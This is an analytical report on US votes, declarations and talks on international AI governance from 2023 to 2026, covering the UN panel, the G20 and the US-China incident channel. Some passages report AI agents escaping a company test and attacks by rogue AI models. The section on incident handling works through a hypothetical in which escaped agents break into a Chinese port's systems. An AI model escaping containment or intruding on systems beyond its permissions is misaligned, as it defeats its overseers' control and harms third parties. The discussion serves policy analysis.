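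The charge of dictating is weak, because the Assembly had told the panel to summarize existing research and not to prescribe policy. Lovelace's complaint about the selection is more plausible. Guterres had chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies, but governments could only accept or reject the list as a whole. Ukraine also objected to one person on the list, a Russian expert who it said had close links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain had its own concerns about independence but still voted for the panel. It then urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

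The United States had at least as much influence on the panel's membership as China. Each country has two experts on the panel, the most the rules allow. The Americans are Vipin Kumar, who works on data mining and high-performance computing, and Martha Palmer, a linguist. They serve as individuals, though, not as representatives of the US government.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the United States as objecting to the panel "as currently constituted", which could mean that Washington would accept a panel chosen differently. But Lovelace also argued that AI is outside the UN's competence, and a better selection process would not resolve that objection.

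No official seems to have explained why the United States let the Assembly create the panel in August and then opposed it in February. The administration's general attitude to international organizations had hardened in between, and in January it ordered the country's withdrawal from 66 of them, including the IPCC. It had not given up on all UN bodies, however. At the February meeting, the Assembly agreed without a vote to appoint an American, Paul Hanna, to the Joint Inspection Unit, which evaluates and investigates the UN's own agencies.

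### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The United States stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue in New York in September 2025, although Microsoft and Meta took part, according to CSIS. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, talked about closing gaps between countries, and Meta encouraged other governments to follow the White House's AI Action Plan.

The first full Dialogue ended in Geneva on 7 July 2026. It is unclear whether the US government took part. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) names several UN officials who spoke, but no US officials. The scientific panel presented its first report, which covers the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and took three months to complete.

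At the opening of the Dialogue, Guterres called for a global governance mechanism and said what any future agreement should contain, including protection for children. American officials who fear that the Dialogue will lead to rules could cite his speech as evidence. However, the Dialogue itself only has to produce a co-chairs' summary, which governments are free to ignore.

### November 2026: a larger opposition

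In late November 2026, the Second Committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development, and deals with support for the panel and the Dialogue. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presented the result as a defeat for the West.

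The United States and the European Union objected for different reasons, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarizes the UN's press release. The United States said the draft favored particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. That process was presumably the coming review of the Global Digital Compact. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also described their objections as mainly procedural.

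The 57 votes against are therefore poor evidence that other countries have adopted the Trump administration's view. The EU had welcomed both the panel and the Dialogue, and objected that Russia was trying to get ahead of an agreed process, while the United States objected to the draft's content. Some countries that did not oppose the text also had reservations. Mexico voted for it but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

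The United States also voted against texts unrelated to AI. It opposed several of the 12 development drafts the committee had approved the day before, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026). It refused to support a draft on sand and dust storms because the text referred to meetings in Tehran. A US vote against a Second Committee draft is therefore weak evidence about AI policy unless the United States gives a reason specific to AI, as it did here.

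### Withdrawals and money

None of the 66 organizations that Trump ordered officials to leave in January 2026 works mainly on AI. The list included the UN System Chief Executives Board, which coordinates the UN's agencies. Under the August 2025 resolution, an inter-agency group on AI that works under the board is expected to help support the panel and the Dialogue. Governments do not sit on the board, so the order probably had little practical effect on AI. The list did not include the International Telecommunication Union, whose AI for Good summit took place alongside the Geneva Dialogue.

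In July 2025, the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, at the end of 2026. UNESCO's members adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and the agency was one of three UN bodies that reviewed candidates for the UN's scientific panel on AI.

The United States has little money to withhold from the panel itself. Before the August 2025 decision, the UN Secretariat estimated the costs it could predict at $12,800 for 2025 and $60,000 to $100,000 a year afterward. The US rate is 22 percent, so its share of $100,000 would be $22,000. The estimate left out travel, which voluntary contributions were supposed to cover, and the cost of meetings whose format governments had not yet settled. Britain supported the resolution but regretted that members could not see the full cost before adopting it.

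The United States failed to stop the panel's appointment, but its unpaid dues to the UN's regular budget may matter more. It is well behind on those dues, and the Secretariat warned that it could carry out the resolution only if it had enough cash. The panel had to rely on existing UN staff and resources, so a general shortage of money could limit its work.

### Do the votes match the speeches?

In August 2025, the United States accepted a panel and a forum without powers but objected to negotiating an agreed text. Kratsios's speech to the Security Council a month later fits that position if he was rejecting only centralized control. The administration's later votes went further than opposing centralized control. It voted against a three-day discussion of military AI and against appointing scientists to the panel to review published research. These votes fit his broader statement in New Delhi,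 eight days after the panel vote, that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI.

The voting record is less consistent with Kratsios's statement to the Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue was acceptable if it did not drift toward governance. Two months later, the United States opposed a draft affirming the UN's role in holding such discussions. The statement and the vote do not directly contradict each other, because the United States objected to how the draft treated different technologies, and a government can favor dialogue while disliking a Russian text about it. But the administration has yet to vote for an Assembly text on AI that shows what kind of UN dialogue it would support.

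None of these resolutions proposed an international AI agency, so the votes are not direct evidence of the American position on inspection or licensing. A government that opposes a panel of researchers seems unlikely to accept inspectors, but some of the American objections concerned the UN itself, and an agency could be set up outside it.

The United States can again contest the panel and the Dialogue in 2027. The second Dialogue meets in New York that year, and its co-chairs will seek the common understandings that Washington opposed. The General Assembly will then review the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins in September, when members may decide whether the two bodies continue. The United States can request a vote but has no veto. The current panel members' terms run until 11 February 2029, three weeks after Trump's presidency is due to end.

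## What the United States has signed and refused at AI summits and in the G20

The UN General Assembly can approve a text over American objections, but a summit declaration represents only the governments that endorse it. Under Biden, the United States joined the declarations of the first two AI summits, at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. It declined to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025, three weeks into Trump's second term, but endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. In 2026 it held the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, and used it to win support for its own text.

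### What a declaration can do

Summit declarations are not binding, but diplomats still argue over single words in them because later texts tend to reuse agreed phrases. Officials can start the next draft from wording that every government has already accepted, and a country that wants to change it has to explain why.

Governments can also use a declaration to set up an institution without a treaty. In April 2009 the G20's leaders announced the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system. It has a permanent secretariat in Switzerland but cannot force any country to follow its recommendations. The AI summits have produced smaller initiatives in this way. Bletchley led to an international scientific report on advanced AI, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, and the Seoul Statement of Intent led to the network of testing institutes.

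Washington has more power over a G20 text than over an AI summit declaration, because the G20 works by consensus and a single determined member can keep a phrase out. The host of an AI summit can publish a declaration with whichever countries agree to it, as France did in 2025.

| Text | US decision | On institutions | US reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Joined | Backed a network of research on frontier AI safety | China's endorsement brought norms closer to US interests |
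| Seoul, May 2024 | Joined | Backed AI safety institutes and cooperation among them | Shared testing work among partners |
| Paris, February 2025 | Declined | "co-ordination in international governance" | Reportedly, the language on multilateralism |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Voluntary platforms and networks | No official reason known |
| Carolina Principles, September 2026 | Proposed | "engagement in international discussions" | Growth and innovation |

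### Bletchley and Seoul

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU resolved to support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety. They did not propose a regulator, and the declaration left each country free to classify risks and write rules as it chose. The Biden administration could therefore sign without giving up anything it wanted to keep. The State Department told senators that the administration also valued China's signature on a text about shared risks.

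The Seoul Declaration, which came from a smaller group without China, went a little further on institutions. Leaders supported one another's efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes and get them to cooperate. The United States already had such an institute and was about to found a network of them, so here the declaration followed American policy.

### Paris

At the Paris AI summit, co-hosted by France and India, the United States declined to sign the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", which China signed (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). The Wire counted 61 countries backing the statement. Britain also refused to sign, partly because it found too little "practical clarity on global governance" in the text, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025).

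The Trump administration does not seem to have officially explained its refusal, apart from Vance's general attack on overregulation. *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a news report reposted by Unique Tokens, quotes an anonymous official from a signatory country who was present for talks on the text and said that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. One of the statement's priorities was "reinforcing international co-operation to promote co-ordination in international governance". Another anonymous source, close to the organizers, told reporters that the refusal was expected given American resistance to strict regulation, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

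The official's account fits the text better, since the Paris statement did not regulate anyone. The signatories pledged to make AI "sustainable for people and the planet" and to protect "gender equality", and six months later American diplomats dissociated themselves from references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals in the UN's AI resolution, which also fits the account. But this is one anonymous remark from another government's delegation. The new administration had also had only three weeks to study a document the French had spent much longer preparing, and it may not have wanted to start by signing somebody else's text.

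### New Delhi

The United States endorsed the AI Impact Summit declaration (2026) in New Delhi, according to a copy published by the Indian embassy in Belgrade. The copy lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. China, Russia and Iran are also among them.

The endorsement looked odd because it came a day after Kratsios told the summit, on Friday, 20 February, that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Governments had not yet issued the declaration when he spoke, as the AFP story in SpaceDaily, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), shows. The White House's account, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), covers the speech and several new export programs but leaves out the declaration, perhaps because staff wrote the account on the day of the speech. The administration does not seem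 to have given an official reason for the endorsement.

The wording of the New Delhi declaration helps explain why the United States signed it after refusing the Paris statement. The Paris statement had called for coordination in international governance. The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "governance" or "multilateral", or mention the United Nations. Its participants promised to work toward a shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty", and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in a text of a few pages. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

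Yet the New Delhi declaration does name some institutions, at least in the loose sense. One is an International Network of AI for Science Institutions, a platform for research bodies to pool their capabilities. Another is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices for making AI secure. Governments "take note of" the first and "recognize the development of" the second. In diplomatic usage, "take note of" means acknowledging that something exists without approving or joining it. By signing the declaration, the United States acknowledged these institutions but did not promise to take part in them or fund them.

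Brookings, a Washington think tank, rightly called the endorsement noteworthy after the refusal in Paris, but the text had changed much more than the administration's position. The endorsement is harder to reconcile with Kratsios's complaint the day before about "purely symbolic" international efforts, since the declaration contains no commitments and seems to fit that description. Signing also spared India, the host, a second public American refusal, at a summit where the US delegation had come to sell American technology. That may have been enough reason to sign, though no official has confirmed it.

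### The request to create no new bodies

Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick hosted a two-day meeting of the G20's technology and trade ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, that began on 1 September 2026. Before the meeting, a White House official said the United States would press member countries not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Reuters, cited in Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Canada signaled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

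It is unclear whether the official meant international bodies, national ones or both. Stan took the request to be mainly about global AI institutions. But "member countries" also establish regulators at home, and the administration has often argued that a new AI regulator would slow innovation in any country. If the request covered national regulators too, it would be in tension with Kratsios's claim in New Delhi that rules for AI must be local. A government that believes this can still advise others on their rules, but the United States would be urging them to adopt its own approach.

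The same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board warned G20 finance ministers that cyber risk driven by AI was the most immediate threat to financial stability. Supporters of the American request could argue that an existing body had spotted the problem, so no new one was needed. Critics could answer that the board exists only because G20 leaders were willing to create it after a crisis, and that a financial body is poorly placed to watch for threats to hospitals or power grids.

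In prepared remarks to the ministers that Reuters saw, Kratsios made a softer version of the request. He asked countries, according to GDN Online, to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations", and told them they "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-a-kind policy problem". Company leaders made the case alongside him, including Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who urged governments to regulate actual harms, not hypothetical ones. That rule would exclude most of the dangers for which people have proposed an international AI agency.

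### What the ministers agreed

The ministers issued two documents on 2 September, and neither asks governments to avoid creating new oversight bodies. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that the Carolina Principles call on countries to avoid new regulatory bodies for AI, but the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) never mentions AI by name.

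The principles list 24 aims in three groups, which follow a technology from research to the market to wide use. Most are about money and procedure. For example, governments aim to attract private investment in basic research, simplify grant applications, buy new technologies for public services, and set up "regulatory sandboxes", supervised settings where companies can test products under relaxed rules.

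The last group comes closest to the American request. Ministers aim to apply each sector's existing rules "where appropriate" and to write new regulation only where existing law is inadequate. They also aim to weigh the drawbacks of adopting a technology late. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that Kratsios, at the closing press conference, said new rules were justified for drone deliveries because existing aviation rules were not written with them in mind.

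This approach makes a new AI regulator less likely, since each existing agency would handle AI in its own field, but it does not rule one out. A government could argue that AI agents that escape from a laboratory and break into other companies' systems are a new problem that sector rules do not cover. The words "where appropriate" would allow this argument without a departure from the principles.

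In the key sentence on international bodies, which appears in both documents, ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" when they govern new technologies, and added that this should leave room for them to take part in talks with other countries. The call to preserve sovereignty is close to what American officials have argued since 2025. The added clause guards against the objection that the UN's Global Dialogue and similar forums conflict with that call. The ministers also supported voluntary cooperation, sharing good practice, and international standards from standards development organizations. They did not discuss an international assessment of the science, incident reports or inspections.

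The longer G20 innovation ministerial statement does deal with AI directly, covering public services, workers' skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains, but it creates no institution. Its plan for workers, an "AI Prosperity Compact", relies on voluntary partnerships with companies and schools. In the part on standards, the ministers said that consumers would decide through free competition which AI models best met their needs, and agreed to "advance measurement science for AI", which is also the main work of the network of testing institutes.

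Some of the statement looks like a concession to other members. It refers to "risk-based approaches" and "human-centric" innovation, terms that the EU uses for its AI Act, and acknowledges the G20's 2019 AI principles. It also uses the word "trustworthy" repeatedly. None of this obliges the United States to do anything, but the American hosts evidently accepted some European vocabulary to reach consensus.

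### American and Chinese accounts of the result

Lutnick called the outcome "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), and told reporters that "all 20 countries" had agreed. He also praised the other delegations for not letting someone stand outside the consensus "just so they can make a point". The United States had itself declined to sign the declaration at the AI summit in France in February 2025.

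The claimed unanimity may not include every G20 member. Both documents are written on behalf of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", unusual wording that could allow for a member's absence, and neither lists the delegations that took part. Trump had said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit.

China's vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, told the G20 innovation ministers' meeting in North Carolina that China supported the UN as the main channel for setting AI standards, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Jiang quoted Xi Jinping's call for an early "global governance framework" with broad consensus, and said China wanted a fair system of global AI governance based on multilateralism and open-source technology.

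The statement included none of this. Its section on standards does not mention the UN. Ministers praised standards that foster "open, fair, non-discriminatory, and transparent market competition", whereas Jiang had asked for a global system of standards that was itself open, fair and non-discriminatory. But the text did not rule out a role for the UN, so each side could sign it and say it fit its own position. China had little reason to object to the sentence on sovereignty, because it guards its own control over technology policy at home and sees no conflict between that and a larger role for the UN. Its signature is therefore weak evidence that Beijing has accepted the American view of global institutions.

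The Europeans also kept their reservations. After the meeting, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice president for technology sovereignty, said governments should work together to prepare for risks such as the recent attacks by rogue AI models, The Star reported. She added that it was "not easy to agree among so many different countries".

In Chapel Hill, the United States secured a phrase in which other governments agreed to preserve national sovereignty in AI. American diplomats can cite it if those governments propose an AI agency. They will have a weaker argument against a forum or a voluntary reporting channel, because the same sentence allows international discussions and the principles endorse voluntary cooperation.

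### The draft for Miami

G20 leaders are due to meet at Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami, on 14 and 15 December. Bloomberg reported in September that the plan was for them to formally adopt the Carolina Principles, which would give the text more weight. By 6 December nobody seemed to have published a draft of the leaders' declaration, so it is unclear whether the declaration will include the principles, repeat the sovereignty sentence or revive the request for no new bodies.

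Most public information about the draft G20 declaration comes from Russian officials, who have said little or nothing about AI. Leaders' representatives discussed the draft in Washington at the start of October, according to Kommersant's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026). A month later, Russian deputy foreign minister Alexander Pankin said the text being drafted focused on the main problems of the world economy, as Karpenko (2026) reported in *МИД России сообщил о подготовке итогового документа саммита G20 в США*. On 4 December, RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026) quoted a Russian ambassador as saying disagreements remained over several sections.

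The known dispute is about trade. According to Bazanov and Kostina (2026) in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, the United States wants leaders to endorse new world trade rules that would in effect legitimize Trump's tariffs, and other members object. The dispute could still affect AI because, if leaders fail to agree on a declaration, the Carolina Principles might remain a ministers' text unless the hosts find a way to adopt them separately.

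The administration may not mind much. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said in July that Washington had stripped the G20's agenda of substance and saw the summit largely as a setting for Trump to meet Xi.

### Britain's plan for 2027

Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit and wants to use it for nearly the opposite purpose. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would seek a worldwide agreement on AI, presenting it as an "honest broker" with good ties to the United States, the EU and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Burnham was about to meet Trump for the first time as prime minister and planned to assure him that Britain would take a measured approach.

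Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact" in a speech on 30 November, which the UK Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He proposed that it cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. An American refusal could therefore delay British legislation as well as a G20 agreement.

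The US government does not seem to have responded publicly to the compact by 6 December. The closest thing to a response came before the compact. In September, Stan (2026) wrote in *'Rise to this moment'* that Trump rejected the global AI rules Burnham was seeking, although Burnham announced that same week that the two countries were building a partnership on AI defense.

The United States would probably resist some of the compact's four parts more than others. Trump officials could easily accept language on beneficial use, since they say much the same themselves. Disclosure of incidents would be harder to accept but not impossible, given that the administration agreed to a narrow arrangement on incidents with China. Resistance to independent checks would depend largely on who did the checking. National institutes already test models with companies' consent, but an international team with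 a right of access would be the kind of authority that Kratsios has rejected since 2025.

Because the G20 operates by consensus, the United States can block the compact there. Britain could then invite willing governments to sign a text outside the G20, as it did at Bletchley. But an agreement on frontier AI without the United States would leave out the country where most of the leading developers are based.

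## Talks between Washington and Beijing on AI risk

Most of the leading AI developers outside the United States are Chinese, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing could cover nearly all frontier AI without a global body. Biden's officials held one round of talks with Chinese officials, in Geneva in 2024, which produced no joint statement. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, but neither government has published rules for using it.

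### One round in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and delegations from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation.

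Before the talks in Geneva, American officials said they wanted to compare views of the risks, not plan joint research, and would not negotiate over limits on China's access to American technology. At the talks, they also complained about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese protested against the technology limits, which they seemed to care about most, and argued that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI.

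The two governments were still discussing a second round when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing that August, but they did not hold one before Biden left office. Neither seems to have given a reason. The dispute over technology limits probably made another meeting less attractive to Beijing, which had also suspended nuclear arms control talks in July over American arms sales to Taiwan. By the autumn, the Biden administration had only a few months left to carry out any agreement.

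### Human control of nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on one narrow point, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so the main news was that China had joined them.

The statement covers the decision but not the steps leading up to it. Software could still interpret the warning data or recommend a response, and a leader with only minutes to decide might have little choice but to trust it. Neither country can check the other's command systems, and neither is likely to allow inspections of its own. The statement was still a useful starting point, because officials could later try to extend the principle to other weapons.

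### How the talks resumed under Trump

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi agreed there to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Biden had agreed to a similar dialogue in 2023.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained that month why the administration was willing to talk. In an interview reported in The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he said he did not think there would be any discussions if China were leading the race. He said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the guardrails "and then roll those out to the world". Many other governments would therefore be expected to follow rules that the United States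 and China had discussed.

The first conversation took place in New York on 20 September, four days before the leaders met in Washington. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, were holding trade talks with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, and the two sides also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports that Bessent called the meeting "very successful". China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

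Discussing AI in trade talks allows faster decisions, because a vice-premier and a treasury secretary can get them from their leaders much more quickly than the officials who went to Geneva could. But it also leaves AI safety to people who work mainly on tariffs, and the AI talks could easily collapse if the trade truce did.

Trump and Xi had both rejected recent calls from the American technology industry to slow AI down, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), a repost of an Al Jazeera story. Trump had called fears of AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race, while Chinese state-backed media had dismissed Dario Amodei's warnings as fearmongering to help America win it, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Given this mutual suspicion, a channel for warnings was close to the minimum the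 two governments could agree on.

### Two texts of the September agreement

The White House published its account of the agreement late on Friday, 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews quotes the passage on AI from each account. Both passages are three sentences long, and they nearly match. Each provides for a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

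The differences are mostly small. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue, while in the Chinese text they agreed to establish it. The next exchange would occur "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese version, so an October meeting would fit only the American wording.

The governments also used different names for the forum. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". The State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and used "AI" throughout. "Super intelligence" usually refers to future systems far beyond human level, so a careless reader might think the channel excludes today's models, though the difference matters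 little if both governments mean the same technology. The White House announced a shared term that the Chinese government did not then use, so one side's account of what the leaders agreed should be read with caution.

The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. Neither version of the AI passage explains how the AI channel would relate to the military one, though some incidents could fall under either, such as an escaped AI agent damaging a Chinese radar station.

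### What Bessent wanted from the dialogue

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, speaking to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. They would also have a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents.

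Exchanging testing practices would make the dialogue more practical and bring it closer to the work of the network of AI testing institutes, which China does not belong to. Bessent did not say that either country would have to adopt the other's methods. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. At these meetings, American officials may therefore compare tests that their own government does not require companies to run.

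A commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out a more ambitious agenda. Wallstreetcn reposted it as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It cites someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to move on to specifics in November. The commentary suggests that they first define a "major risk" and a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. The last suggestion goes well beyond anything Bessent described, because a penalty for failing to report would make reporting mandatory.

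### The session promised for November

The promised November session does not seem to have taken place as a separate meeting. On 17 November, the two governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, in a caption to a commentary by Gilad Abiri, the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the session as scheduled for November. By 6 December, neither government appeared to have announced a meeting, a list of participants or a result.

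Officials may have met privately. The governments could also count Trump and Xi's conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November as fulfilling their commitment, since they promised only an "exchange" in both texts. But the two presidents also had to cover Taiwan, fentanyl and tariffs, so they are unlikely to have settled how to classify an AI incident. The next obvious opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

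### Shenzhen and military AI

On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on a principle for military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters story, quotes him describing the principle in three ways. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

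These versions would have very different effects. A rule requiring human involvement in every military decision could forbid defensive weapons that both countries have, which fire on incoming missiles faster than a person can react. A rule about launching major operations would restrict much less, since a general could approve an attack and then let a swarm of drones choose its own targets for days. "Involved" is also vague, because it could mean that a person makes the decision or only that someone has a chance to stop it.

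According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published by China's state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua reported no agreement on military AI. It said Trump mentioned "super intelligence", along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation.

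The evidence for the agreement itself is a television interview with one official, Bessent. He was in a position to know what the leaders had discussed, and Xi's general remark is consistent with his account. The 2024 nuclear statement is better established because both governments published the same commitment, though it covered only one kind of weapon. Neither government has announced a way to check compliance with the agreement or the statement.

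### An incident, step by step

Suppose that on a Friday night, AI agents escape from a test at an American company, as OpenAI's did in July, and get into the computers that run a Chinese container port, stopping its cranes. The company's engineers notice within an hour and shut down the agents they can find.

The company has the facts first, so the US government depends on someone there to report them. The September agreement is between governments, and nothing published about it requires companies to report. If the company's lawyers spend the weekend deciding what to disclose, Washington has nothing to send Beijing through the channel until they finish.

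Once Washington knows of an incident, officials must decide whether it is serious enough to report. Bessent used the word "serious" without defining it. An incident that shut down a port would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a government should report agents that entered the port's network, read some files and left, although Beijing might find such an intrusion more suspicious than a stopped crane. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, and the governments have published nothing since then that clarifies this.

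An American official then has to send a message to someone in China. Bessent and He Lifeng led the talks, but neither runs an office that responds to computer intrusions. Public statements do not identify who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes. The choice could affect how the Chinese read the message, since they might see a note from the Treasury as diplomacy but the same note from the Pentagon as an admission.

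The sender would also need to know how soon to send a warning and how much to disclose. Bessent expected prompt warnings but set no deadline. To help the port, Washington might have to describe the flaw that let the agents in, which American ports could share. Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested that the two countries begin with limited technical exchanges that omit sensitive details. That would be safer but might not give the port enough information to restart its cranes.

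The Chinese then have to decide whether to believe the warning. Their engineers can confirm from the port's computers that an AI agent was there, but not whether it escaped by accident or an intelligence agency sent it. The best evidence would be in the American company's logs, and no public document gives China a right to see them. Beijing might reasonably think that a government carrying out an attack would send the same message.

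It is also unclear what either government must do next. Washington might be obliged to order the company to stop the test, to help China with repairs, or to do nothing beyond sending the message. China might be obliged to show some restraint before retaliating. EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could misread a technical failure as an attack.

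Bessent described a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models. He did not explain whether the Chinese, if they discovered the agents in this example first, could use the channel to ask whether the agents were American. Such an inquiry might prevent more harm than a voluntary report, because the government whose port has stopped working has the strongest reason to act quickly.

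### What nuclear hotlines specify

Some commentators have compared the new channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union set up that link in 1963, after important messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It was a teletype line, which printed text, not a telephone. The agreement specified the cable's route and a backup radio link, and each government promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader.

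The hotline agreement left almost all decisions about using the hotline to the leaders. It provided for use "in time of emergency" but did not define an emergency or require anyone to send a message. A separate agreement in 1971 added duties for nuclear accidents.

| Question | AI incident channel, 2026 | Hotline agreement, 1963 | Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message? | A "serious" incident, undefined | An emergency, undefined | Listed events, including an accident that might detonate a weapon |
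| Who communicates? | Not stated | Heads of government | The two governments, mainly by hotline when urgent |
| How fast? | Promptly, according to Bessent | Prompt delivery to the leader | Immediately |
| Is there a duty to act? | None stated | No | Yes, to try to make the weapon harmless |
| Can the other side verify? | Not stated | No | No |

The AI channel's lack of detail is therefore less unusual than it appears. Washington and Moscow took eight years after opening their hotline to agree on a list of events they had to report, and the AI agreement was less than three months old in early December. But in 1963 the negotiators had at least settled what equipment to use and who would receive the messages. The 1971 agreement also allowed a government to request information about an unexplained nuclear incident. A similar provision for AI would solve the problem of a victim noticing an incident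 before the other government does.

The nuclear agreements needed no verification partly because each country's satellites and radars could detect a missile launch or an explosion. No equivalent system exists for detecting an escaped AI agent, whose origin and purpose may stay unclear for weeks. An AI channel probably needs more detailed rules about evidence than the hotline did.

Equipment and rules also do not help if one side will not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin. Beijing has at times used silence to show anger. The AI channel would have to work during the kind of dispute in which Chinese officials have refused to talk.

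### Whether two countries are enough

One argument for a two-country channel is that developers in the United States and China account for most of the danger, so the two governments could cover most of it by testing their models well and warning each other of failures. Two governments can also agree faster than 193 and share details that neither would give to a UN committee. A misunderstanding between these two would be worse than almost any other, since both have nuclear weapons and each already suspects the other of hacking its infrastructure.

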